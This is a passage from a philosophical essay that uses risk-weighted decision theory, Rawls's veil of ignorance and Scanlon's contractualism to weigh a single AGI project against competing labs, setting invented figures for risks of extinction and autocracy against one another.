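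Buchak counts the unequal policy in steps. Everyone gets at least 1. On top of that, 80% of people get at least 3 more, 30% get at least another 2, and 1% get another 1. Someone who maximises expected utility would multiply each extra gain by the chance of getting it. Buchak's chooser first adjusts the chance with a risk function, r, which expresses how much she cares about gains that arrive only when things go well. Buchak's example of a cautious function is r(p) = p², which turns an 80% chance into a weight of 0.64 and a 1% chance into a weight of 0.0001. The policy then scores

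1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) = 3.1001

and the cautious chooser prefers the policy that gives everybody 4. Buchak calls this method risk-weighted expected utility. If r(p) = p, it gives Harsanyi's answer, and if anything less than certainty has a weight of zero, it gives the same answer as maximin.

Buchak thinks that many attitudes to risk are rational, so she needs a reason for people behind the veil to share a cautious one. She starts with choices we make for others. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and you don't know whether it is a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. You might try heat on yourself, but you should give him ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or you know that he would take the risk. Her general principle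 is that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to the choice behind the veil, where nobody's actual attitude to risk counts.

Anyone who decides whether to merge the AI companies is in a similar position, because they are choosing for billions of people whose attitudes to risk they do not know. Buchak's principle is a good reason for them to put extra weight on the bad outcomes. But they cannot use it to work out which option is safer when one carries a bigger risk of death and the other a bigger risk of tyranny.

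Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that Buchak was wrong to adopt Harsanyi's assumption that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak also assumes that each policy leads to a known distribution of lives, but nobody knows what distribution an AGI policy would produce.

### An example with invented numbers

Applying these rules to a single project requires probabilities and utilities. The ones below are invented only to show how the rules work. Death is worth 0 and a good life is worth 1. Life under a permanent autocracy is worth t, which might be close to 1 if the autocrats were mild, or below 0 if the life were worse than death. For simplicity, everyone shares the same fate.

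| | Death | Permanent autocracy | Good life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing projects | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Single project | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The single project halves the risk of death because it doesn't have to race, and it triples the risk of autocracy because it has no rivals to restrain it. The expected utility of competing projects is 0.70 + 0.10t, and that of a single project is 0.60 + 0.30t. These are equal when t is 0.5, so a person who maximises expected utility should choose the single project only if t is above 0.5, meaning that she would rather live under the autocracy than toss a coin between death and a good life.

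The general condition is that the single project wins if

(fall in the risk of death) > (rise in the risk of autocracy) × (1 − t)

Here 1 − t is what a person loses if she gets autocracy instead of a good life. With the figures above, the condition is 0.10 > 0.20 × (1 − t), which again means t must be above 0.5.

Buchak's chooser with r(p) = p² cares more about avoiding the worst outcome. If t is between 0 and 1, death is the worst, autocracy comes next and a good life is best. Competing projects give an 80% chance of doing at least as well as autocracy and a 70% chance of a good life, so they score

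(0.64 × t) + 0.49 × (1 − t) = 0.49 + 0.15t

The single project gives chances of 90% and 60%, and scores

(0.81 × t) + 0.36 × (1 − t) = 0.36 + 0.45t

The chooser now prefers the single project if t is above about 0.43. A more cautious chooser would accept even worse autocracies to lower the risk of death. With r(p) = p⁵, the threshold falls to about 0.26, and with r(p) = p¹⁰ it falls to about 0.08.

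If t is below 0, then autocracy is worse than death, and both rules favour competing projects. The single project cuts the risk of death by 10 points but raises the risk of autocracy by 20. A cautious person would now choose competition, since autocracy is the outcome she most wants to avoid. So a defender of a single project has to persuade people both that they should play safe when the stakes are this high and that death is the worst possible outcome.

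Maximin does not favor either option. Both might end in death or in autocracy, and whichever of these is worse, the worst possible outcome is the same for both options. Harsanyi mentions that Rawls breaks ties by comparing the second-worst positions, then the third-worst. But the second-worst and best outcomes are also the same here, and only their probabilities differ.

The coin toss is a less reliable test for cautious people. Suppose someone who weighs chances by r(p) = p² is indifferent between autocracy and a coin toss between death and a good life. The coin toss is worth only 0.25 to her, so autocracy is too, which is well below the 0.43 she would need to prefer the single project. To prefer it, she would have to value autocracy more than a 66% chance of a good life. Researchers who measured t by asking people about gambles could get the wrong answer if they ignored how much those people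 dislike risk.

The middle way also has a problem. According to *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), applying Buchak's method to uncertain prospects can lead to choices that go against what every rational individual prefers. Something similar can happen here. Suppose that everyone on Earth maximises expected utility and thinks that t is 0.47. They all prefer competing projects, by 0.747 to 0.741. A planner who chose for them using the more cautious r(p) = p² would pick the single project, by about 0.57 to 0.56. The margins are tiny, but it would be odd to tell people that they have hypothetically agreed to a project that every one of them would turn down. Buchak could reply that we should go by people's real attitudes to risk when we know them, which is sensible when everybody shares the same fate. But then the verdict depends on what real people think, which the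 veil was supposed to set aside.

### How bad would autocracy be?

The argument depends heavily on t, so a defender of a single project has to say how bad life under a permanent autocracy would be. Bostrom and colleagues give one reason to think it would be very bad: most people would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. Both options give power over one life on average, so anyone who prefers the certain one must value control over the first life more than control over each of the next nine, on average. The paper concludes that a good scheme should spread power widely enough for individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights. It also argues that most people would gain from an insurance scheme that shared out some of the proceeds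 of advanced AI, because an extra dollar means less to the rich than to the poor and nobody is sure who will build the technology.

The paper gives no survey to support its claim about power, but the claim is easy to believe. A person who loses the lottery has no say over where she lives or whom she marries, and ruling any number of people could not make up for that risk. The argument also shows how little ambition can count behind the veil. If 800 people ruled a world of eight billion, the chance of being one of them would be one in ten million. Even if ruling were worth a thousand good lives, that chance would add only 0.0001 to t. The founder of an AI company may think his own chance is far better, but behind the veil he would not know that he was the founder.

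The argument, however, is more about how power should be distributed in the end than about how many projects there should be. A single project that gave everyone enforceable rights could pass this test, and several companies owned by a handful of billionaires could fail it. Competing projects do not guarantee people control over their own lives either. In the example above, they leave people with a 30% chance of losing it through death or autocracy. So the lottery gives people behind the veil a reason to set t low and to insist on safeguards in any project they accept, but not a reason to reject a single project that reduces the risk of death enough.

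An autocracy with superintelligent AI might be able to persuade or condition people until they enjoyed their lives and wanted no others. Harsanyi asks the chooser to value each position with the tastes of the person in it, so if everyone in the autocracy were perfectly content, the chooser would have to set t close to 1 and would almost certainly prefer a single project. Rawls has a principle that blocks this argument. He imagines a psychological process that could convert two people with different religious beliefs to each other's views. Both would eventually accept their new beliefs sincerely, but he says that we may not put them through it against their will. People in the original position want to protect their convictions, whatever those turn out to be. Rawls is more convincing here, because a chooser who doesn't know her own convictions still has reason to fear a regime that could replace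 them.

The example also ignores when superintelligence would arrive. Bostrom and colleagues think it might soon lead to technology that frees people from ageing. If they are right, a chooser who might turn out to be eighty has reason to want it quickly. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of the world's population, so roughly 7% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. That would offset most of the 10-point reduction in the risk of death that the single project provides in the example. These deaths count against a single project only if it would be slower than competing projects, and Forethought was unsure whether merging the Western laboratories would speed up or slow down progress.

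### Trading freedom for survival

Rawls would object to weighing freedom against survival at all. His principle of equal liberty takes priority over his principles about wealth and opportunity, and "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". A society may not give up its citizens' basic rights to make them richer. If the same rule forbids any trade between freedom and survival, a single project that puts freedom at risk would be unjust, whatever the value of t.

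Rawls's priority of liberty does not rule out restricting liberty to prevent extinction, because his argument for it is about prosperity. He argues that people who are sure of a decent minimum would not risk their liberties for "greater economic and social advantages". Survival is not such an advantage, since people must be alive to exercise any liberty. A restriction that prevents extinction can therefore count as a restriction for the sake of liberty.

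Rawls discusses a similar case, in which city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree by treaty to enslave them instead. He thinks this might be defensible as an improvement, provided that all citizens risk capture, the cities are roughly equal, their free citizens accept the treaty, the masters don't treat the slaves too severely, and slavery does not pass to the children. He also expects the cities to give up slavery in time, because exchanging prisoners would be better still.

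A permanent autocracy could not meet these conditions. The people who set it up would not run the same risk as everyone else, because they would expect to be the rulers. Its subjects' children would be born into it without having accepted it, and Rawls says that nothing in his example justifies hereditary slavery. A permanent regime also leaves no room for the later improvement that made the treaty tolerable. Emergency measures are easier to defend on his view. A government might close private laboratories for ten years, or inspect every large data centre, until researchers knew how to control the systems they were building. Rawls thinks an economy can be just with or without private ownership, so the companies could not object that closing their laboratories took away a basic liberty.

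This still doesn't settle what to do about a risk of autocracy. Choosing a single project would make autocracy more likely, but it would not be the same as choosing autocracy. If Rawls's rule forbade every policy that increased the danger to liberty, it would rule out having an army. On the other hand, he says that people in the original position would want to secure their liberties directly, without relying on "speculative actuarial calculations". That is a good reason to reject a project whose defenders say only that it will probably not turn into a tyranny. They would have to show who could stop it if it tried. But the case for competing projects also rests on speculative calculations, about whether any of the companies will lose control of a system that kills everyone. So Rawls's rule is more useful for ruling out some kinds of single project than for choosing between a single project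 and a race.

### Disputed probabilities

Many people will suspect that the exercise is circular. Someone who fears misalignment will assume that a single project greatly reduces the risk of death and conclude that everyone would agree to it, while someone who fears governments will assume that it greatly raises the risk of autocracy and conclude that nobody would. Small changes to the invented numbers can change the verdict. In the table below, competing projects still carry a 20% risk of death and a 10% risk of autocracy, and only the single project's risks change.

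| Single project's risk of death | Single project's risk of autocracy | It wins by expected utility if t is above | It wins by Buchak's rule, with r(p) = p², if t is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Changing the risk of death by five percentage points moves the threshold by about a quarter of the distance between death and a good life, and experts' estimates of that risk differ by far more than five points. Choosing between Harsanyi's rule and Buchak's moves the threshold much less.

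The veil cannot settle these disagreements. If people keep their own beliefs about AI behind it, they will reach different conclusions, and there will be no agreement to appeal to. If they lose those beliefs, they have nothing to calculate with. Rawls lets them know the general facts about human society, which works well for facts that nobody seriously disputes, such as that people respond to incentives. But the chance that a superintelligence will be misaligned is seriously disputed. Whoever sets up the thought experiment could supply a figure, but it would reflect only that person's beliefs.

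They could instead treat every outcome as equally likely. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* links Harsanyi's theory to this principle, which it attributes to Pierre-Simon Laplace. The principle is plausible for which of eight billion people the chooser will be, because she has no reason to think any one of them more likely than another. It's much less plausible for the outcomes of AGI. If death, autocracy and a good life each have a probability of one third, both options have an expected utility of (1 + t)/3, and the chooser has learned nothing about either. If she divided good lives into rich and comfortable ones, she would get different numbers without knowing anything new.

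The objection is right that a defender of a single project cannot avoid the dispute about risk by appealing to the veil. But the veil still supports some conclusions that hold for a wide range of beliefs. If a single project would cut the risk of death by more than it raised the risk of autocracy, it would also give people a better chance of a good life. Anyone who thinks autocracy is better than death but worse than a good life should then choose it, whether she follows Harsanyi or Buchak. If a single project would raise the risk of autocracy without reducing the risk of death, nobody with those values should choose it.

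Harsanyi's point about bets also lets us infer what people must believe if their choices are consistent. Someone who maximises expected utility, thinks t is 0.5 and still prefers competing projects must believe that a single project would raise the risk of autocracy by more than twice as much as it would lower the risk of death. Forethought could plausibly believe this, since it expects a single project to improve safety a little and concentrate power a lot. A critic would find it harder to defend if she thinks that racing companies have a one in three chance of killing everyone and that a single project would cut this to one in ten. That is a fall of about 23 percentage points, so she would have to believe that a single project makes permanent autocracy at least 46 points more likely.

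## Principles no one could reasonably reject

Behind the veil, one chooser stands in for everybody, so she can accept a disaster for a few people if the average outcome is good enough. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test that considers each person's objections separately. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject. A defender of a single project who relies on Scanlon therefore needs a principle that permits the project and that nobody could reasonably reject, including the founder of a rival laboratory and a prisoner of the government that controls the project.

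The people in Scanlon's theory, unlike those in Rawls's, know who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that they take other people into account because they want to be able to justify themselves to them. Rawls looks for principles that everyone would choose, while Scanlon looks for principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". Scanlon requires this agreement to be unforced, whereas Hobbes accepted the submission of a conquered people as valid consent.

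### Comparing complaints one at a time

Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who has touched exposed wires during the World Cup final. He is getting very painful shocks, and the only way to free him is to shut down the broadcast for ten minutes. The combined annoyance of millions of viewers might exceed his pain, but Scanlon thinks you should free Jones however many people are watching. Each viewer can object only on her own behalf, and missing ten minutes of football is much less bad than his pain.

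One reason not to add up different people's burdens is that nobody experiences the total. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that if two people in a room both have toothache, neither of them suffers twice the pain.

Complaints must also be generic, meaning that anyone in the same position could make them. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) includes this limit in a version of the test for household robots. A founder who has dreamed since childhood of building superintelligence cannot complain about the loss of his dream in particular, but he can complain about the burden on anyone whom a government shuts out of their chosen work.

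*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains that it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. To apply this test, you find the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, then choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. This resembles maximin, but Scanlon also allows complaints that are not about how well or badly a life goes. The encyclopedia's example is a rule that assigns burdens by race. A person could reject that rule because it fails to respect her, even though a random rule might impose the same burdens.

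Some critics think Scanlon's test is circular. If people can reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, then we must already know which acts are wrong, and the test is redundant. Scanlon's defenders answer that "it is wrong" is not an admissible reason to reject a principle. A person who rejects a single AGI project must therefore object to what it would do to her, and cannot simply call it illegitimate.

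### A principle for a single project

Scanlon did not write about AGI, so the following principle is an attempt to state what a defender would need. *When several developers are racing to build superintelligence, one body may develop it and bar the others, if this substantially lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.*

People could object to this principle, or to its alternatives, on several grounds. A misaligned system may kill them if rivals race to build AGI. They may spend their lives in subjection to a ruler or faction that captures a single project. A monopoly or a ban could deny them the medicines and tools that AGI would bring. They may bear a risk for other people's benefit and have no say in a decision that could end their lives.

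The table compares these complaints across four arrangements. In a pause, governments stop everyone from developing more powerful systems for some years. The ratings are rough judgements about whoever would have the strongest complaint, assuming governments enforce the rules imperfectly.

| Complaint | Regulated competition | Pause | National project | Coalition project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from misaligned AI | Serious: companies still race within the rules | Slight while it holds, serious if somebody cheats | Serious: foreign rivals keep racing | Moderate: fewer rivals remain outside |
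| Subjection | Moderate: one company could still pull far ahead | Slight | Very serious: one government controls everything | Serious, though members can watch one another |
| Loss of access | Slight | Very serious for people whom AGI might have cured | Serious for foreigners | Moderate for people outside the coalition |
| Risk without benefit | Serious for people in poor countries | Slight | Very serious for foreigners | Moderate if members share the benefits widely |
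| No say | Serious for foreigners | Moderate for citizens of states that did not agree to it | Very serious for foreigners | Moderate for people outside the coalition |

The national project does worst because foreigners bear as much of the extinction risk as citizens do but get neither a vote nor a promised share of the benefits. The other three are harder to rank, because that depends on how dangerous regulated competition is and how easily someone could capture a coalition. The disagreement about probabilities that complicated the veil of ignorance argument also matters here, since nobody can judge how strong a complaint about misalignment is without some idea of the risk.

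The comparison does show that the principle is faulty, because it doesn't specify the alternative to a single project. If a law like the one Amodei proposes would lower the risk about as much, someone who fears subjection can reasonably reject the principle. To avoid this objection, the principle would have to permit a single project only when no less burdensome arrangement would be about as safe. Forethought's view that merging projects would improve safety only a little is a reason to doubt that this condition holds.

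The companies have a weak case against a merger. Their founders would lose control of their life's work and their engineers might have to change jobs, but these losses are small compared with a serious risk of death. A government could compensate the owners for their property. Under Scanlon's test, the people who would live under the project are the ones with a strong case against barring rivals, because the burdens on them could be as grave as the danger the project reduces.

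The size of the reduction in risk also matters. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation), a post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies Scanlon's ideas to charity. It concludes that donors should generally fund interventions such as malaria nets before work on extinction risk. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 of the world's eight billion people on average, but no individual's chance of survival would rise by more than one in 10,000, and a child in a malarial region may gain much more from a net. The post concedes that work on AI would take priority if the danger were high enough and the reduction large enough. Similarly, if a single AGI project lowered the risk by one in 10,000, anyone who stood to lose much more than that could reject it, even though it would save many lives on average.

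### Complaints before and after the harm

Nearly every harm in the table is a risk, as are most harms in ordinary life. Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even someone who aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger is not certain to kill you, because the gun might misfire. Scanlon's followers therefore have to decide how strong a complaint about a risk is. Some measure it by each person's prospects beforehand (an ex ante complaint), while others look at the harm that somebody ends up suffering (an ex post complaint).

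Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). His main example, which Rüger describes, concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Only one of three vaccines can be produced. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The third saves 999,000 children completely but does nothing for the other 1,000, whose identities are known in advance because of a genetic peculiarity.

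On the ex post view, you should choose the first vaccine. With the second, some child will almost certainly die, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who limps. Frick would choose the second. Suppose that for one of the children, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine gives her 8. The second gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick the second, and the same is true for every other child. Whatever happens, you can tell each family that you did what was best for their child. You could not say this to the 1,000 named children if you chose the third vaccine, although it would kill about as many as the second. Rüger notes that Scanlon originally took the ex post view but has since changed his position and credited Frick.

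The ex post view seems to forbid too many ordinary activities, such as flying. Parts sometimes fall off aeroplanes, and one will foreseeably, eventually injure somebody on the ground who never flies. That injury is worse than what any passenger would lose if planes stopped flying. Endörfer defends the ex post view but thinks that compensation makes many such activities permissible, because an injured person whom the airlines have fully compensated no longer has the strongest complaint.

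### Shared fates and persecuted minorities

Ex ante and ex post contractualism hardly differ on extinction. In the invented figures from the veil, competing projects have a 20% risk of killing everyone and a single project has a 10% risk. Each person's chance of dying this way is therefore 20% or 10%, and so is the chance that somebody does, because either everyone dies or nobody does. Endörfer counts an ex post harm at full weight only when it is nearly certain that someone will suffer it. When that is less certain, ex post contractualists can discount the harm by its improbability, though they disagree about how. If they use the chance that somebody suffers it, they get the same figures as Frick.

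If each of the eight billion people had a separate 10% chance of dying instead, some deaths would be certain. The ex post complaint would then have its full weight, while the ex ante complaint would still have only a tenth of it. This has an odd result. On an ex post view that discounts in this way, the certain death of one unknown person grounds a stronger complaint than a 10% chance that everybody dies. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that comparing individual complaints misses part of what is so bad about extinction. (Whether people who would never be born could complain is a separate problem.)

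The ex ante and ex post views also have different implications when the harm falls on a minority. Suppose that competition carries a 1% risk of extinction. A single project would remove that risk, but a faction is certain to capture the project and imprison eight million opponents, one person in a thousand, for life. If nobody has any idea who the opponents will be, the project spares each person a one-in-100 chance of death and gives her a one-in-1,000 chance of prison. Everyone's prospects improve, so nobody has an ex ante complaint. But somebody is certain to go to prison, and on the ex post view that person's complaint counts in full. A complaint about extinction counts for only a hundredth as much as one about certain death. The prisoner can therefore reject the project, even though competition would kill 80 million people on average.

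The ex ante verdict depends on everyone being equally ignorant of who is in danger, but in practice people have a fair idea. A journalist who criticises her government runs a greater risk than an accountant who keeps quiet, and so does a member of a minority that earlier governments persecuted. Suppose all eight million prisoners would come from a group of 80 million people like the journalist. Her chance of prison would then be 10%, ten times the chance of death that the project spares her. She is in much the same position as the children whom the third vaccine cannot help, so she can reject the project even on Frick's view.

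Rüger thinks it should not matter whether anybody knows which children the vaccine cannot save. He changes the third vaccine so that doctors have tested all the children and identified the 1,000 it cannot save, but a computer failure has erased the names. Every child again has a 99.9% chance, so on Frick's view the vaccine becomes acceptable, although nothing about the children or the vaccine has changed. The equivalent for AGI would be a project whose managers have already drawn up a list of people to arrest. As long as the list stayed secret and followed no visible pattern, everyone's prospects would look the same, and the managers could claim that nobody had a complaint.

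In another of Rüger's examples, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one box, which would kill the person inside, or at the 25 others, where thicker glass would stop the bullets but the hostages would be permanently scarred. The scars would lower the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should let one person die to spare 25 people from scars. Rüger considers this the kind of adding up that contractualism was meant to avoid. The example is less damaging than he thinks, because if the figures are right, every hostage would want you to choose the weak box. This reply depends on your not knowing who is in it.

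Frick has a partial answer to the secret list. He considers a very expensive test that could identify the doomed children, and says that you may go ahead without it because there are justifiable limits on what you have to spend on finding out. This implies that ignorance is no excuse when the information is easy to get, and it is easy to discover that journalists and persecuted minorities would be in danger. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a different answer, which is to discount complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk as it appears to people with limited knowledge. Those on a secret list would then keep strong complaints. But Rüger doubts that such objective probabilities exist. They would also be of little use for misalignment, because whether a particular training method produces a dangerous system may already be settled. If so, the objective risk is close to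 either zero or one, and the 20% only measures our ignorance.

Frick's view also makes a pause harder to defend. He imagines a miner, Jones, who is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could instead reduce each of 100 future workers' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because a complaint about certain death is stronger than any one worker's complaint about two percentage points of risk. A man dying of a cancer that AGI would probably cure is in a similar position. Even if a pause lowered everyone else's risk of death by ten percentage points, his complaint against the pause would be stronger than anyone's complaint against going ahead.

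But Frick admits that his view goes too far if there are 1,000 future workers and so 20 expected deaths. At some point he would let the greater loss of life override the comparison of complaints. Ten percentage points of risk for eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, so his exception would easily permit a pause. Rüger objects that a theory is not worth much if it relies on other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. The objection is serious here because decisions about AGI always affect billions of people, so the exception could settle most of them and leave few to the comparison of individual complaints.

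### Compensation for risk

Bostrom and colleagues use the girl in the Azerbaijani village, who has never heard of AI, to argue that those who impose a risk owe something to everyone who bears it. They think fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits that matches her risk if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that other people's activities impose on them. The principle matters most when compensation after the harm would be impossible, because the victim would be dead or the person responsible could not pay. They say policymakers should apply it with care, since innovators who had to pay for every risk they caused but got no reward for the benefits they spread would take too few useful risks.

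The principle applies to any developer, so it counts against today's companies as much as against a single project. It might even be easier for a single project to meet, because one organisation would hold all the proceeds and could promise everyone a share.

Whether people are compensated before or after a harm matters. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a plane. His risk was one in a million, and $500,000 would make up for the injury. Airlines could promise to pay him that if he is hit, or give him 50 cents in advance and nothing later. Both offers have the same expected value, so an ex ante contractualist who assumes people are neutral about risk has no reason to prefer the first. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his 50 cents. Dissidents could make the same objection to a project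 that paid everyone a small sum in advance and then refused to compensate the people it had imprisoned.

No one could be compensated after extinction, so the girl would have to be paid in advance. At Jeb's rate, a 10% risk would cost $50,000 a person. For eight billion people, that comes to $400 trillion, more than three times what the world produces in a year, even if we value a life no higher than Jeb's arm. A risk of one in a thousand would cost $500 a person, or $4 trillion in all. So full payment in advance is conceivable only if the danger is already small.

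Bostrom and colleagues instead propose to give her a share of the benefits, which she would collect only if she survived. If her share made her life twice as good, she would gain on average even with a 10% risk of death, and because she is poor she might gain more than most people would. The share would address her complaint about bearing a risk without benefit, but she could still complain that nobody asked her before imposing the risk.

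### Unchecked power that nobody abuses

Suppose a single project succeeds and the people who run it are kind. They cure diseases, imprison nobody and don't interfere with elections, but no one could stop them if they changed their minds. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition think that people who live at the mercy of others are unfree even if they come to no harm, as a slave with a gentle master is.

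Scanlon's theory allows a complaint of this kind, since a principle can be objectionable for how it treats a person as well as for what happens to her. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people load five of a revolver's six chambers, aim it at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and pay full compensation for any injury. He thinks anyone could reject this rule because of the kind of conduct it permits, whatever the odds of injury and however generous the compensation. He counts stigmatising people and threatening their autonomy as such conduct. Rulers whom nobody can remove threaten the autonomy of everyone they rule, even if they never give an unwelcome order.

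People can object to someone having power over them even if that person never uses it. If you learned that your neighbour had a key to your house and could walk in whenever he liked, you could object even if you were certain he never would. A sceptic can reply that unused power harms nobody and is frightening only because someone might abuse it. The complaint about subjection already covers that risk, the sceptic would say, so a separate complaint about power would count it twice. But your objection to the neighbour's key doesn't depend on any risk of abuse. That objection would be much weaker than a complaint about a burglary, and weaker still compared with a complaint about a serious risk of death.

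Treating unchecked power as an automatic veto, as Endörfer treats the revolver, would be a mistake because it would also rule out competition. A company that won the race would be just as unchecked.

The complaint is strongest when checks would barely reduce safety. Endörfer cites a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that people can reject a risky practice if a lower level of risk would bring a similar benefit. The same reasoning can apply to power. If a project with outside auditors and removable leaders would be about as safe as one without them, people can reasonably reject the one without them, even if they trust its managers completely. A defender would then have to justify each unchecked power by showing that the project could not prevent a catastrophe without it. Keeping a dangerous model's weights secret might pass this test, but keeping the project's budget secret probably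 would not.

### When people rank liberty and survival differently

Two sisters might accept the same risk estimates and still disagree. One would accept a higher risk of death to avoid living under a permanent autocracy, so she wants to reject a single project. The other would put up with almost any government if it made her children more likely to grow up, so she wants to reject competition. If both rejections are reasonable, every option is wrong, which makes no sense when one of them has to happen.

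Scanlon's requirement that complaints be generic removes some of the difficulty. The sisters may not appeal to their own temperaments, only to the reasons that people in a given position normally have. (In Marcos-Vidal and colleagues' version for robots, by contrast, each person's own values help determine which of her reasons count.) But people normally have strong reasons to want both liberty and survival, and when forced to choose, many have submitted and many others have died resisting. Knowing what people normally care about does not tell us how they should trade off liberty against survival.

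The rule about greater burdens is more helpful. Each sister can reject the other's option only if the strongest complaint against her own is weaker. If subjection and death are about equally heavy burdens once discounted by their probability, neither sister can show this, so both options are permissible. That avoids the absurd result, but a government still has to choose between them.

Scanlon argues that when complaints are equally strong, the number of people who have them can be decisive, so if you could save either one person or two others from death, you should save the two. Other contractualists dispute this. Applying Scanlon's view to the sisters would mean counting how many people would be worse off under each option. This is close to taking a vote, except that people would be counted by what they stood to lose, not by what they preferred.

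Often a third option will give both sisters less to complain about. Suppose that a coalition project with outside inspectors and removable leaders would cut the risk of death nearly as much as an unchecked monopoly, and would carry only slightly more risk of autocracy than competition. The sister who fears death and the sister who fears autocracy would each have a slight complaint against it, but a weaker one than she has against the other's first choice. Each could therefore reasonably reject the other's first choice, and neither could insist on her own.

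## Whose agreement is imagined

The two sisters disagree, but both get to object. Foreigners, people not yet born and AI systems can object only if whoever designs the thought experiment includes them, and one group could agree to a single AGI project that another would reject.

Suppose a country with 4% of the world's population can either build AGI alone or share the project with everyone. If it goes alone, its own citizens get lives worth 10 and everybody else gets lives worth 4. If it shares, everybody gets a life worth 6. Behind a veil that covers only the country's citizens, people would choose to go alone, because each would get 10 instead of 6. Behind a veil that covers the whole world, Harsanyi's chooser would share, since going alone gives an average of 4.24, and a maximin chooser would share too. Harsanyi's chooser would prefer going alone only if the citizens' lives were worth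 more than 54, nine times as much as the shared life.

### Peoples or persons

Rawls's original position contains the citizens of one society, which he treats as closed. People enter it by birth and leave it by death, and it has no dealings with other societies. So he never meant the original position for decisions that affect foreigners, although a president who makes such a decision by asking only what Americans would agree to is using it that way.

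*The Law of Peoples* applies the veil again to relations between countries, in what Rawls calls a second original position. Each person behind it now represents a people, meaning a society whose government answers to it and which offers other societies fair terms. The representatives know that their peoples are liberal democracies, but not how large, rich or powerful they are. Rawls asks them to consider eight familiar principles of international law, rather than pick from a long list of theories, and argues that they would see no reason to depart from them. Under these principles, peoples respect one another's independence, keep their treaties, are equal parties to the agreements that bind them and do not intervene in one another's affairs. They go to war only in self-defence and fight within limits, honour human rights, and help peoples who are too badly off to have a decent government.

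Rawls does not discuss AI, but these principles count heavily against an AGI project run by one country alone. If the project gained a decisive strategic advantage, other peoples would stay independent only as long as that country's government let them, and they would be bound by an arrangement they were not party to. The project's defenders could not reply that the world as a whole would gain more than some countries would lose, because Rawls thinks that no people would accept another people's benefits as outweighing its own hardships.

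They might appeal to self-defence instead. If a foreign laboratory could launch a misaligned system that killed everyone, then destroying the laboratory might count as defending one's own citizens. But the foreign government could say the same about the national project, so this principle would give each side a reason to attack the other. A treaty would be better. Rawls allows peoples to form joint organisations in which larger peoples contribute more and receive more, so his representatives could agree to a shared AGI project.

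They would not speak for everyone, though. Rawls extends the agreement to societies he calls decent, which are not democracies but respect human rights and consult their members. He leaves out tyrannies. In "The Law of Peoples" (Rawls 1993), the essay that preceded the book, he thinks it obvious that dictatorships cannot be members in good standing. Their subjects keep their human rights, which bind every society, but nobody behind the veil represents them, even though a farmer in North Korea would run the same risk from a misaligned superintelligence as anyone else.

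The political theorist Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that everyone on Earth belongs behind a single veil of ignorance, and the philosopher Thomas Pogge defended a similar view a decade later. Beitz reasoned that trade, investment and international finance already join people in a worldwide scheme of cooperation, which produces benefits and burdens that would not exist if each country were self-sufficient. Because this cooperation extends across national borders, people choosing principles for it should not know their nationality. Beitz thought they would apply Rawls's difference principle to the whole world, to benefit the worst-off people and not just the poorest states.

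The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* describes a simpler objection to Rawls. Nobody earns the country or the class they are born into. It therefore seems inconsistent to object when class determines people's prospects but not when citizenship does.

In his essay, Rawls thought there was "no clear initial answer" to the question of where to start. He began with peoples partly because they already exist, and any principle for them has to be acceptable to their public opinion and their governments. In the book he was firmer, arguing that a global veil would give everyone on Earth the rights of citizens in a liberal democracy, so liberal countries would have to push all other societies to become liberal too. That would assume, without argument, that no other kind of society is acceptable.

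Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, objects that Rawls makes allowances for non-liberal societies abroad but none for people with non-liberal views at home. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls ignores the worldwide institutions that shape every country's prospects, and that even representatives of peoples would choose quite different principles if they considered those institutions.

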